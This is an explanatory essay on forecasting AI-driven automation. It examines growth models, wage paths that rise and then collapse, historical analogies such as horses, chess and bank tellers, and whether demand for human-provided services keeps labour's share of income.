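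The cases differ noticeably in capital share before they do in growth, because in this model growth differs between them mainly through the capital share. With a higher share, more of the economy benefits from fast-improving machines. At the private-business speed today, each extra percentage point of capital share adds a little under 0.06 percentage points to growth, so the three-point gap at 95 percent would change growth by about 0.2 points, which ordinary fluctuations would hide for years. Differences in income per person take even longer to become noticeable, because they build up from the differences in growth.

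The capital share is also hard to interpret. It rose by nine points between 2000 and 2023, three times the gap at 95 percent, for reasons economists still dispute. The model puts the 2023 share at 37 percent, but the actual figure was 42. That five-point error is larger than the difference a forecaster would be trying to detect.

The paths coincide for so long partly because of how Jones and Tonetti built the cases. The incomplete case differs from the baseline by a tiny reduction in f, less than a thousandth of f's value at the tasks firms are automating now. The reduction matters only at the hardest tasks, where f itself is tiny.

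A larger set of permanently human tasks would be detectable sooner. If machines could never do 10 percent of tasks, and nothing else in the model changed, the capital share would be about 1.5 percentage points below the baseline once machines did 83 percent of tasks. At the private-business speed, machines reach that level in the early 2030s. The 75 years therefore apply to a permanent human share of about 3 percent. A forecaster who suspects a much larger share could soon start looking for a fall in the capital share. The recent rise in the capital share is slight evidence against her view, although market power and other causes could be offsetting a fall.

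### What a forecaster learns from a shared path

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three cases a one-in-three chance, and the economy then follows the faster simulation until 2040. By then, growth has reached nearly 10 percent, people earn more than twice what they would have on the old trend, and machines do over 90 percent of tasks. These changes would be dramatic, but they occur in all three cases, and even the capital shares differ by less than a percentage point. The likelihood ratio between any two cases is about 1, so she should still give each a one-in-three chance. The data would rule out a stall at 85 percent of tasks, which the economy has already passed, but not a stall in the last few percent.

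Forecasters face a milder version of this problem over the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares a modest scenario, in which AI raises American output in 2030 by 1.6 percent, with an extreme one, in which it raises output by 32 percent and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The muted labour-market effects so far fit both scenarios, which diverge almost entirely after 2027. But the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI spreads, so a few more years of data should distinguish them. Waiting helps much less with the last 3 percent of tasks, because the evidence comes only when the economy has almost reached them.

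### Whether the model leaves out too much

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. One omission is innovation aimed at bottlenecks. In the simulations, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so no number of ideas helps where f is zero. Real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding back production.

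In the model, that incentive could become much stronger. In 2023, workers earned 58 percent of income from 19 percent of tasks, or about 3 percent of income for each percentage point of tasks. In the baseline, by the time people do only 5 percent of tasks, each point earns them almost 13 percent of income. Anyone who automated one of those points would be competing for about four times as large a share of income as in 2023. This is a good reason to doubt that tasks will stay human merely because nobody has tried hard enough to automate them. It is a weaker reason where the obstacle is a law or customers' preference for a person.

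Coey also doubts that the equation for research will stay the same once AI does research. AI may help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ. If φ rises only from −2 to −1.8, Φ at the private-business speed is 1.02 and growth in the baseline eventually explodes, but growth over the first 20 years is only about a tenth of a point higher. Again, a parameter that decides the endpoint barely affects the data a forecaster would use to estimate it.

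The model also omits AI that improves itself. It has a single stock of ideas, so better AI speeds up AI research only by raising output as a whole. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models separate research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as task automation advances fast enough.

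Coey also suggests treating AI agents as a growing stock of digital workers, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. He notes that the model may be biased against growth because it assumes machines never make people better at the tasks they are doing. An AI assistant that helps a negotiator close deals faster, for example, eases a bottleneck without automating the negotiation.

These criticisms apply most strongly to the dates, since an economy with self-improving AI could automate more than 95 percent of tasks far sooner than 2100. But the capital shares in the table depend on the level of automation, not the year, so faster progress alone would shorten the shared path without making it more informative. It would also leave less time to act on the evidence once the cases diverged. Innovation aimed at bottlenecks could change the table by raising f at the hardest tasks. A forecaster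 who expects such innovation should start with a higher probability of full automation, but her reason would be an argument about incentives rather than the trend.

### Testing the hardest tasks

The cases differ in how well machines can do the hardest tasks, so testing machines on those tasks would give the most direct evidence. Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that they think people will probably keep doing for decades: looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a building under renovation, teaching a kindergarten class, closing a sensitive business deal and playing sport for a living.

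Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another, and that economic data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the effect. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's more recent simulations. It also predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of the five tasks economic growth requires.

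That last condition weakens the test. Bayesian Investor accepts that dementia care and sport may be hard to automate but says that growth doesn't need them. If robots could rewire buildings by 2031 but not run a kindergarten, both sides could claim to have been right. A forecaster should decide beforehand which tasks count as essential.

Success would also be much stronger evidence than failure. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that rewiring is permanently human work, and that if it isn't, robots have a 20 percent chance of mastering it by 2031. Success would show that robots can do rewiring. Failure has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8, and would lower her probability that robots will ever do it from 50 to 44 percent. Even success at rewiring would not show that robots can do the other tasks on the list, and the incomplete case requires only 3 percent of tasks to remain unautomated.

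A test can be informative even when machines aren't competitive. If a robot could rewire a house at 50 times an electrician's price, no firm would use it, so the task count and the capital share wouldn't move. But f would no longer be zero for that task, and in the model steady progress would eventually make the robot competitive. With machines gaining 3.6 percent a year on people, a 50-fold disadvantage disappears in about 110 years. At 9.5 percent a year, it takes a little over 40. Both times would be shorter if wages rose relative to the cost of machines.

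Measuring these disadvantages across many tasks could even help distinguish full automation from the baseline. In the baseline, each halving of the remaining human tasks makes the next task about 15 times harder for machines relative to people, without limit. In the full-automation case, the difficulty levels off, and the hardest task is about 1,400 times harder than the ones firms are automating now. In the incomplete case, the difficulty becomes infinite with 3 percent of tasks left. A forecaster would need estimates of what machines would cost at work they currently do very badly. Pass rates don't provide these estimates because they count near misses and hopeless attempts alike as failures.

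## Trends that reverse or break before the end

A forecaster with good cost estimates for the hardest tasks could still misread what happens before machines take over those tasks. Wages can rise for decades and then fall, even if automation increases the whole time. A machine can also improve steadily for a century while displacing hardly anyone, then replace most of its competitors within a generation.

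### How automation raises wages and then lowers them

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more hour of work adds to output, a standard result that Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses to explain why better technology and more equipment can raise pay. When every task is essential, automating one of them changes the value of that extra hour in two ways:

1. Plentiful machines replace scarce people. Output rises, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable.
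2. The displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks. Each of these now gets more human time, so another hour adds less.

The second effect starts small and grows. If people do 100 tasks and lose one, each of the other 99 gets about 1 percent more workers. If people do ten tasks and lose one, each of the other nine gets about 11 percent more. The first effect weakens as automation proceeds, because the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks.

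The table below uses the formulas in Korinek and Suh's model to show how these effects combine, with 10 units of machinery per worker and a sigma of 0.5. Output, wages and time per task are multiples of their levels without automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine time per automated task | Human time per remaining task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
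| 70 percent | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80 percent | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90 percent | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91 percent or more | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, and fall by about three quarters by the time machines can do 90 percent. Output doesn't fall at any stage. In the last row of the table, workers are no longer scarce, and some of them do automated tasks alongside machines.

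More machines would move the peak in wages. If the economy doubled its machinery when machines could do 80 percent of tasks, the wage would rise from 3.7 to 7.7. Wages therefore fall only when automation outpaces investment, and a forecaster who tracks only automation can't tell when that will happen.

Autor and Kausik estimate whether today's economies have passed the point in automation where wages peak. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. In the United States and the eleven other industrialised countries they studied, the actual labour share is above that level, so further automation should raise wages. This is some reassurance about the next step in automation, but less about later steps. An economy in the 50 percent row of the table has not reached its peak either, yet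 its workers would end up with less than a third of their current pay if automation continued without new machines.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios that begin with the same economy, in which machines can do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. The scenarios differ only in how fast the remaining tasks are automated and whether some never are.

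| Scenario | What happens to human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Their share shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero | Rise throughout, roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | They disappear over 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | They disappear over 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
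| Bout of automation | Many disappear within a few years, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

Under the paper's parameters, the starting wage is about 2.8 times the floor, which is what people would earn if nothing were automated. A collapse to the floor therefore cuts pay by almost two thirds.

The collapse comes early because machines don't have to master the hardest tasks first. With the initial stock of machines, people stop being scarce once machines can do 82 percent of tasks. The aggressive scenario reaches that level in 2.7 years. The baseline scenario would take almost 11 years with no new machines, but it takes longer because people build more.

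In the bout-of-automation scenario, AI might quickly take over office work while laws or customs reserve some other tasks for people. At first there are too few machines to do all the tasks they are capable of, so displaced workers compete with them and wages fall to their lowest level. But investment continues, and around year 9 there are enough machines that labor becomes scarce again and wages resume rising.

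In year 5, wages in this scenario are much the same as in the aggressive scenario, where workers never become scarce again. A wage collapse is so far only weak evidence that human work has lost its value for good. Better evidence is whether any tasks remain that machines can't do, and how fast the economy is adding machines.

Wage growth can reverse even in the business-as-usual scenario. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Wages rise for the first decade both in this version and in the one where they rise forever.

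Average wages can also keep rising after most workers' wages have started to fall. In another extension of the model, people differ in how easily machines can replace them. Automation lowers the value of most people's work, while a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which models AI in much more detail, produces a similar rise and fall. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to train AI, and larger training runs make more tasks automatable. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" that do those tasks, and the economy reinvests part of their output in AI.

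The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours used the model to plot wages over time in *How not to lose your job to AI*. Under the default settings, wages rise about tenfold and then plunge in the late 2030s, when AI removes the last human bottlenecks. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, also by 80,000 Hours, adds that in the model AI can do 10 percent of tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s, but wages keep rising until around 2037 and then crash to zero.

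In this run, wages keep rising for several years after AI becomes able to do everything, probably because the computing power to run it is scarce. If so, workers could be getting the fastest pay rises in history when AI can already do all of their work.

80,000 Hours reports that wages rise indefinitely if people stay necessary for 1 percent of tasks, although its chart shows wages levelling off at a high level. Under the weak-link argument, wages should level off if nothing makes people better at that 1 percent.

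The tenfold figure deserves little weight. Epoch AI says the current version of its model doesn't include wages, and 80,000 Hours' original chart plots what an additional person adds to output, which equals the wage only in a competitive market. Epoch AI also warns in its documentation that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions, may contain optimisation errors and aren't Epoch AI's forecasts. Under the default settings, the simulated world immediately puts 20 percent of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

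The crash also depends partly on GATE's assumptions that every task becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation, and that AI without a body can fully replace people even in physical work. The model is useful for showing how wages could behave on the way to full automation, but it can't be evidence that full automation will happen.

### Partial and full automation

The economist Jakub Growiec explains the reversal by looking inside a single task. In the model of Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, a task consists of two essential steps. A translation agency, for example, might have to draft each text and then check it. As machines become more plentiful and productive, the agency passes through up to three stages:

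1. Machines draft some texts, while people draft the rest and check everything. Labour's share of income falls.
2. Machines do all the drafting and people only check. Checking becomes the bottleneck, so wages and labour's share rise.
3. Machines start checking too. Labour's share falls towards zero.

If machines can't check, the agency never leaves the second stage, in which wages approach a ceiling and labour's share approaches 100 percent. If machines can check, the agency still goes through the first two stages in the same way, because people remain the cheaper checkers until machines are plentiful enough. The two cases therefore look the same in data on wages, income shares and output until the third stage begins.

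In the full-automation case, labour's share of income falls, rises and then falls again, so a falling share could belong to the first stage or the last. Growiec thinks it very unlikely that the last stage has begun. Published estimates for the United States disagree about whether machines are becoming easier to substitute for people. Some show substitution getting harder since the 1980s, as his model predicts for partial automation, while others show it getting easier.

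His example from business is photography. Kodak automated parts of the process for decades and employed about 145,000 people at its peak. Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen in 2010, let people share pictures without any human work by the company. It sold for over a billion dollars two years later. The contrast is imperfect, because Instagram's users took their pictures with phones that other companies' workers designed and built. But it shows how a firm can benefit from automating some steps and then lose its business to one that automates the rest.

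Wages stop rising at the third stage in Growiec's basic model but collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because the last tasks stayed human for different reasons. In Growiec's agency, machines could always do the checking but cost too much, so human pay rises only until machines become cheaper. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can't do a task at first, and by the time they can, people may be earning far more than a machine costs, so their pay can fall a long way.

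### Why rising wages fit both endings

Employment in single occupations has already reversed this way. 80,000 Hours recounts how American banks installed cash machines in the 1990s and cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and then fell as customers moved to online banking. In 2005, rising employment looked like proof that tellers' jobs had survived automation, but online banking had yet to reduce them.

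Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Automation took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, leaving expert work for fewer, better-paid people. Inventory clerks lost their more complex tasks, and their occupation became easier to enter, employed more people and paid less. Rising pay can therefore accompany a shrinking human role, and *The unexpected sign that AI may soon take your job* (MacLellan, 2024) suggests that workers should treat rising pay as a warning.

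Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that human work will eventually lose its value. If she thinks wages are 90 percent likely to rise over the next decade whether or not that happens, ten years of rising wages will leave her estimate at 50 percent. Rising wages would change her estimate much only if she had expected wages to fall early on the way to full automation.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which they must do in person. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall. But automation can't lower wages in this model unless the share of people employed in intelligence work falls, so a steady share would be good evidence that the reversal hasn't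 begun.

A falling share would be only a warning, since automation may raise output enough to make up for the crowding. In a simulation where the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence work and level off some time later. If the stock instead doubles every 24 months and remote services can easily replace physical ones, wages rise and then fall.

### Steady progress and sudden replacement

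A trend can also mislead when its direction never changes. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in the essay *Horses* (December 2025) that steady technical progress can have sudden effects on whoever it replaces, and gives three examples:

- Steam engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries. Horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, and then 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.
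- Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 percent.
- Experienced staff at Anthropic used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Then the company's AI, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80 percent of the questions to staff had gone.

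The reasoning behind the examples is sound. A farmer choosing between a tractor and a team of horses buys whichever does the job more cheaply. A tractor that costs twice as much per acre as horses doesn't replace any, and neither does one that costs 10 percent more. Once a little more progress makes the tractor cheaper, the farmer switches, and if most farmers face similar costs, they all switch at around the same time. But the changes in the examples were less sudden than the essay makes them seem.

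### What happened to American horses

The US agricultural census counted horses on farms throughout this period.

| Year | Horses on American farms |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 4.3 million |
| 1860 | 6.2 million |
| 1900 | 18.3 million |
| 1910 | 19.8 million |
| 1920 | 19.8 million |
| 1930 | 13.5 million |
| 1940 | 10.1 million |
| 1950 | 5.4 million |

The number of farm horses fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, well short of 90 percent. The decline began earlier, from a peak that annual government estimates put at about 21 million around 1915, and farms lost almost a third of their horses in the 1920s. Horses and mules together numbered about 25 million in 1920, and that total took until about 1960 to fall by nearly 90 percent.

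The earlier part of the table counts equally against the idea that engines had no effect on horses. The number of horses more than quadrupled between 1850 and 1910, while steam railways spread across the country. Jason Crawford explains in the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024) that railways carried goods over long distances but couldn't deliver them to farms and houses. Trains replaced some horses but created work for many more, and a census report of 1860 already described an "extraordinary increase" in the number of horses. Population growth and new farmland must have contributed too.

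The trend for horses both broke and reversed. For most of the nineteenth century, the number of horses grew as engines improved, much as wages have risen with automation. An observer in 1910 with sixty years of data would have had good statistical reason to expect the pattern to last.

### How long chess programs took

The Elo formula converts a gap in ratings into an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win:

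expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. An expected score of 90 percent requires a d of about 382, and 10 percent requires about −382. Dropping from 90 to 10 percent therefore takes a change of about 763 points, or a little over 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years at that rate, a grandmaster who started at 90 percent would have dropped only to 34 percent. For the essay's dates to be right, programs would have had to gain 76 points a year.

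The starting date is also doubtful. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but it ran on special hardware that ordinary players didn't have.

Even at the corrected pace, the outcome moves much less evenly than the rating.

| Time at 50 points a year | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|
| 20 years before the program draws level | 99.7% |
| 15 years before | 98.7% |
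| 10 years before | 95% |
| 5 years before | 81% |
| Level | 50% |
| 5 years after | 19% |
| 10 years after | 5% |

The program gains 250 rating points in every five-year period. The grandmaster's expected score falls by one percentage point in the first period shown and by 31 percentage points in the five years before the two are level. Jones is right that most of the progress doesn't show in the results, but the change is still slow enough for a grandmaster to anticipate it.

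Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same game. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace reports that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. Grace's calculations put the range of human chess players at roughly 2,000 rating points, so a program gaining 50 points a year needs 40 years to cross it. It overtakes beginners first, then club players, then grandmasters. Grace's account is compatible with the earlier one because each player is overtaken fairly quickly, even though overtaking all of them takes decades.

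The same should hold for work, as long as people and tasks differ widely in how hard they are to automate. Grace argues that a general AI made of many narrow skills, each crossing the human range at a different time, probably wouldn't cross it much faster than the individual skills do. She also gives reasons why general AI might cross it faster. Doubling the hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 points stronger, whereas a very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggests about 300 points per doubling. At those rates, crossing 2,000 points would take 33 to 67 doublings for chess programs but only about seven for a system that scaled like a brain. She calls the correlations behind the 300-point estimate problematic.

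The pace of progress can also change, as it did in computer Go. In January 2015, Grace described Go programs as getting close to the best humans after slow progress. Fourteen months later, AlphaGo, which combined neural networks and search in a new way, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

### The questions at Anthropic

The Anthropic example is the closest of the three to the question of jobs and has the shortest history. It covers one kind of task at an AI company, whose staff had unusually good access to the technology and no reason to distrust it. New employees also didn't have to reorganise anything to use it, because they could ask Claude what they would otherwise have asked a colleague.

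The number of questions also grew sharply, and six months after it started, Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. If new employees would otherwise have asked their colleagues as many questions as before, Claude replaced about 3,200 human answers a month and gave nearly 27,000 that staff would not have been asked for. Most of the growth therefore came from new demand, so treating all of Claude's answers as lost human work would overstate the loss.

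Jones kept his job because answering questions was only part of it. A machine can take over one task very suddenly while the job that includes it changes slowly, as happened with bank tellers and cash machines.

### Why transitions take longer than the technology

Crawford's history of the steam engine gives further reasons to expect delay. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. According to Roots of Progress, an astute observer could have predicted immediately that engines would make horses obsolete. The prediction would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

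Several problems slowed the spread of steam power. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not grindstones or saws. It burned so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine. It was too heavy to move itself. Steam engines took more than fifty years to spread through factories and about a hundred to reach ships and railways. They never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damaged the soil, and tractors spread only after the invention of the internal combustion engine.

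Electric motors were quicker but still took about fifty years to transform factories. Swapping one big steam engine for one big motor brought little benefit. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which meant replacing most of the equipment.

Crawford expects AI to raise growth greatly in the end, but over decades. Later results have weakened part of his argument. In late 2024 he listed little ability to plan among AI's shortcomings. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index has since risen to 16 percent, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and then to 41.3 percent in Anthropic's results of November 2026. His point about reorganisation has held up better, because it concerns what firms must do after the technology works. A hospital that wants AI to run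 its wards has to change its records, staffing and legal responsibilities, while an employee can ask AI a question without any such changes.

### Tracking the cause and the threshold

When an effect is sudden, watching the outcome gives little warning. Twenty years before a chess program draws level with a grandmaster, the grandmaster scores 99.7 percent against it, which a hundred games would hardly distinguish from 100 percent. But the program also plays weaker opponents, and those results give it a rating. If its rating is 1,000 points below the grandmaster's and rising by 50 a year, it should draw level in about 20 years. If the true pace could be anything from 30 to 70 points a year, the estimate ranges from 14 to 33 years, which is imprecise but much more informative than the grandmaster's record.

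The method requires a measurable cause, the rate at which it is changing, and the threshold at which its effect begins. For automation, the most useful cause to measure is how much it costs for a machine to do a particular task to the required standard, and the threshold is how much it costs for a person to do it. If a machine costs eight times as much as a worker and its cost halves every year, it becomes competitive in three years.

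The threshold also moves when automation elsewhere raises wages, because the remaining human tasks become more expensive and machines come closer to being worth using. Rising wages can therefore help cause the automation that ends the rise. If the worker's pay rose 4.7-fold, as at the peak of the wage table, the machine's eightfold cost disadvantage would shrink to 1.7-fold and take about nine months to disappear instead of three years.

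A forecast based on a steady trend can still fail if it uses the wrong measure of progress. The fuel efficiency of steam engines would have been little help in predicting when farmers would give up their horses, because the obstacle was the engines' weight. Likewise, written exam scores may be little help in predicting when AI will replace a nurse if the obstacle is a robot's sense of touch or a hospital's legal liability.

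In Epoch AI's GATE model, automation depends on the computing power of the largest training run. It begins to spread at one level of computing power and finishes at a higher one, and the user chooses how far apart the two levels are. If computing power grew tenfold every two years, automation would take 12 years from start to finish with levels a millionfold apart, but only four with levels a hundredfold apart. Computing power grows equally smoothly in both cases, so a forecaster who tracks it perfectly still needs evidence about how widely tasks differ in the computing power needed to automate them.

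An optional part of the model assumes that investors don't know whether the last threshold exists. They consider several possible curves for the share of tasks automated. The curves coincide at first, then one rises to 100 percent while the others level off at different lower shares. As training runs grow, investors can rule out a lower ceiling only when automation passes it. They can estimate how soon automation will reach the next possible ceiling by measuring the growth of training runs, but they can't learn in advance whether it will stop there.

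The measure to track for overall wages is the ratio of machine time per automated task to human time per remaining task. In the wage table, this ratio falls from 10 to 4.3 while wages are still rising from 3.3 to their peak of 4.7, and people stop being scarce when it reaches 1. No statistical agency publishes this ratio, and estimating it would require knowing which tasks machines can do and how much machinery could do them. Rough estimates of what it would cost to use machines for the remaining tasks would also help show how far wages could fall. If machines can already do those tasks at a high price, that price limits how high pay can climb. Pay for tasks that machines can't do at any price has no such limit, and a breakthrough could lower it a long way.

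## Whether demand for human work outlasts automation

Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them, however capable machines become. If robots played the violin perfectly, many concertgoers would still pay to hear people play. Goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them are called human-intrinsic goods. The work of providing them depends on customers' preferences rather than on protection by law or custom, unlike the jobs that Korinek and Suh think society might reserve for people.

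A long trend seems to favour goods and services that depend on human work. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 percent do today. Machines made food cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent more on manufactured goods and later on services such as schools, restaurants and medical care, which take a lot of human work. This trend suggests, but does not establish, that people will keep moving their spending towards human work as they get richer, and that labour will therefore keep a large share of income at the endpoint too.

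Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, builds on this history in *What will be scarce?*. He draws on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which uses household data from the United States and India and postwar figures for 39 countries. Cheaper food changes spending by altering relative prices and by leaving people with money to spare, so they start to buy what richer people buy. Imas reports that the second of these, the income effect, accounts for over 75 percent of the historical shift between sectors. But a family that spent more on nursing as it grew richer may have wanted a human nurse, or it may just have wanted nursing, which no machine could provide at the time.

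### A two-good example

Suppose people provide one service, machines make everything else without any human work, and people spend all their income. Labour's share of income is then the fraction of spending that goes to the service. If that share starts at 10 percent, it rises if spending on the service grows faster than income and falls if it grows more slowly.

| Extra spending on the service when income rises 10 percent | Labour share today | After income rises tenfold | After income rises a hundredfold |
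|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 percent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 percent | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 15 percent | 10% | 32% | 100% |

The pattern in the bottom row can't continue after income has risen a hundredfold, because people would have to spend more than their entire income on the service.

Early data would barely distinguish the two middle rows. When income has doubled, labour's share is 10 percent in one row and 11.5 percent in the other, but after a hundredfold rise one share is two and a half times the other. A forecaster who extrapolates from a doubling also has to assume that the same pattern continues at incomes not yet observed.

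### Trammell and Patel's premise

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assume full automation. Until now, they argue, production has required both machines and workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating machines lowered the return on them and raised wages. Once machines can work without people, additional machines stay useful and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition and kept saving, or to their heirs.

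In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define full automation as requiring abundant capital and machines that can make every good or a close substitute for it. People can still give concerts under this definition, as long as buyers don't rapidly shift their spending towards human concerts when machine-made entertainment becomes plentiful. Assuming full automation in this sense therefore already assumes an answer to the question about demand, because an economy where buyers did make that shift wouldn't count as fully automated, even if its machines were just as capable.

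One piece of evidence cited for the premise is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for machines that could automate all human work was just after 2100. The survey is evidence about what machines will be able to do, but weak evidence about whether customers will accept them as substitutes for people.

In an Economic Forces essay responding to Trammell and Patel, Brian Albrecht argues that capital's share of income can keep rising without reaching 100 percent. He also argues that a machine's earnings depend on how much consumers value its products, so its return can fall when buyers have had enough, even if the machine works as well as ever. He adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete. If they lose 30 percent of their value every year, they must earn enough to cover that loss as well as the return savers require to keep investing.

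The argument from obsolescence is weaker than the argument about value, because the progress that makes last year's machine worthless also lets a saver buy a better one for the same money. Albrecht says he doesn't know how far consumers will turn away from human services. His objection allows for a lasting labour share but gives little reason to expect a large one.

### How new goods change the answer

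Trammell took up demand directly in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He begins with the case against his own conclusion. Even a mild taste for human services could push labour's share towards 100 percent, because machines can multiply while the amount of human work per person can't. A version of his model describes a person's well-being, u, as

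u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add at most N to well-being, and human services can add at most 1. Prices follow the value of one more unit. If N stays fixed, each doubling of K eventually cuts the value of one more machine-made good, and so its price, by more than half. Total spending on machine-made goods then falls even as their quantity grows.

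Trammell argues that N doesn't stay fixed, because people invent new goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people had horses, cheese and yurts. The economist could have predicted that people would eventually have enough of all three and spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero, largely because people now buy cars and smartphones, which offer things that no number of horses could.

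The table works out labour's share for three speeds of invention. N and K both start at 10 and L stays at 1.

| Machine-made goods per person | N stays fixed | N rises as the square root of K | N rises in proportion to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Tenfold | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| Hundredfold | Nearly 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

All three economies have the same taste for human services. In the middle one, labour's share falls to about 6 percent by the time machine-made goods have risen fourfold. It is still below its starting point when they have risen tenfold, but later climbs to 89 percent. Extrapolating the early decline would give the wrong endpoint.

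Trammell expects invention to stay fast enough to keep labour's share falling, because advanced machines would do the inventing. People would invent new kinds of performance too, but he points out that the human body limits what performers can do, while machines could make a practically unlimited range of things. He notes that spending on research and development has risen from less than 1 percent of American output before 1950 to 3.5 percent. That rise fits his account, but it can't show that future inventions will be as attractive as cars were.

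Trammell uses Coca-Cola as a business example. The original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though the company could limit supply to the most profitable quantity. The drink was distinctive, but it still lost share because rivals developed so many others. The comparison is less convincing for services in which the person matters more than a brand does. Trammell grants that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play, and that even an enormous effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to their favourite athletes.

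### Time, other scarce goods and saving

Human services also take up the customer's time. A concert takes an evening, and if machine-made entertainment became far more enjoyable, some people would decline a free concert ticket. Trammell compares this with someone who prefers Waymo's driverless cars and so wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Time limits demand for live performances more than demand for handmade chairs, but chairs take up space in the house. The argument is weakest where human work adds to a machine-made experience without displacing it, such as a human guide on an otherwise automated holiday.

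Natural resources, unspoilt beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce, as human work will, and rivals may keep spending on lawsuits, advertising and weapons to outspend each other. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American output, and wages in those industries equal less than 0.6 percent of output. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent. So the scarcity of human work doesn't by itself show that it will receive most of the income.

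Saving can reduce labour's share of income even if tastes never change. Suppose capital owners fall into two equally rich groups. One reinvests all its returns in machines, while the other spends all its returns, as workers do their wages. If half of all consumer spending goes to human services, labour receives a third of income. If the reinvested wealth then grows 10 percent a year for 50 years, and machines can build machines without human help, labour's share falls below 1 percent. Half of all consumer spending still goes to human services, but consumer spending has become a tiny part of the economy.

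In a June 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Imas replied that if people had enough of what machines make, the return on capital would fall and the rich would save less and consume more. He noted that consumers had kept people employed even as investment grew since 1820. But past investment also employed people to build factories and machines, and Patel pointed out that robots could do that work in future. Trammell added that some of the rich may always want more capital, for instance to explore the universe, and that they would save the most and end up with most of the wealth.

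Trammell concludes that human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the decline in labour's share but not reverse it. He also describes two outcomes in which the share stays above zero without helping most workers. It could settle below 5 percent, or a few star entertainers could receive most of it.

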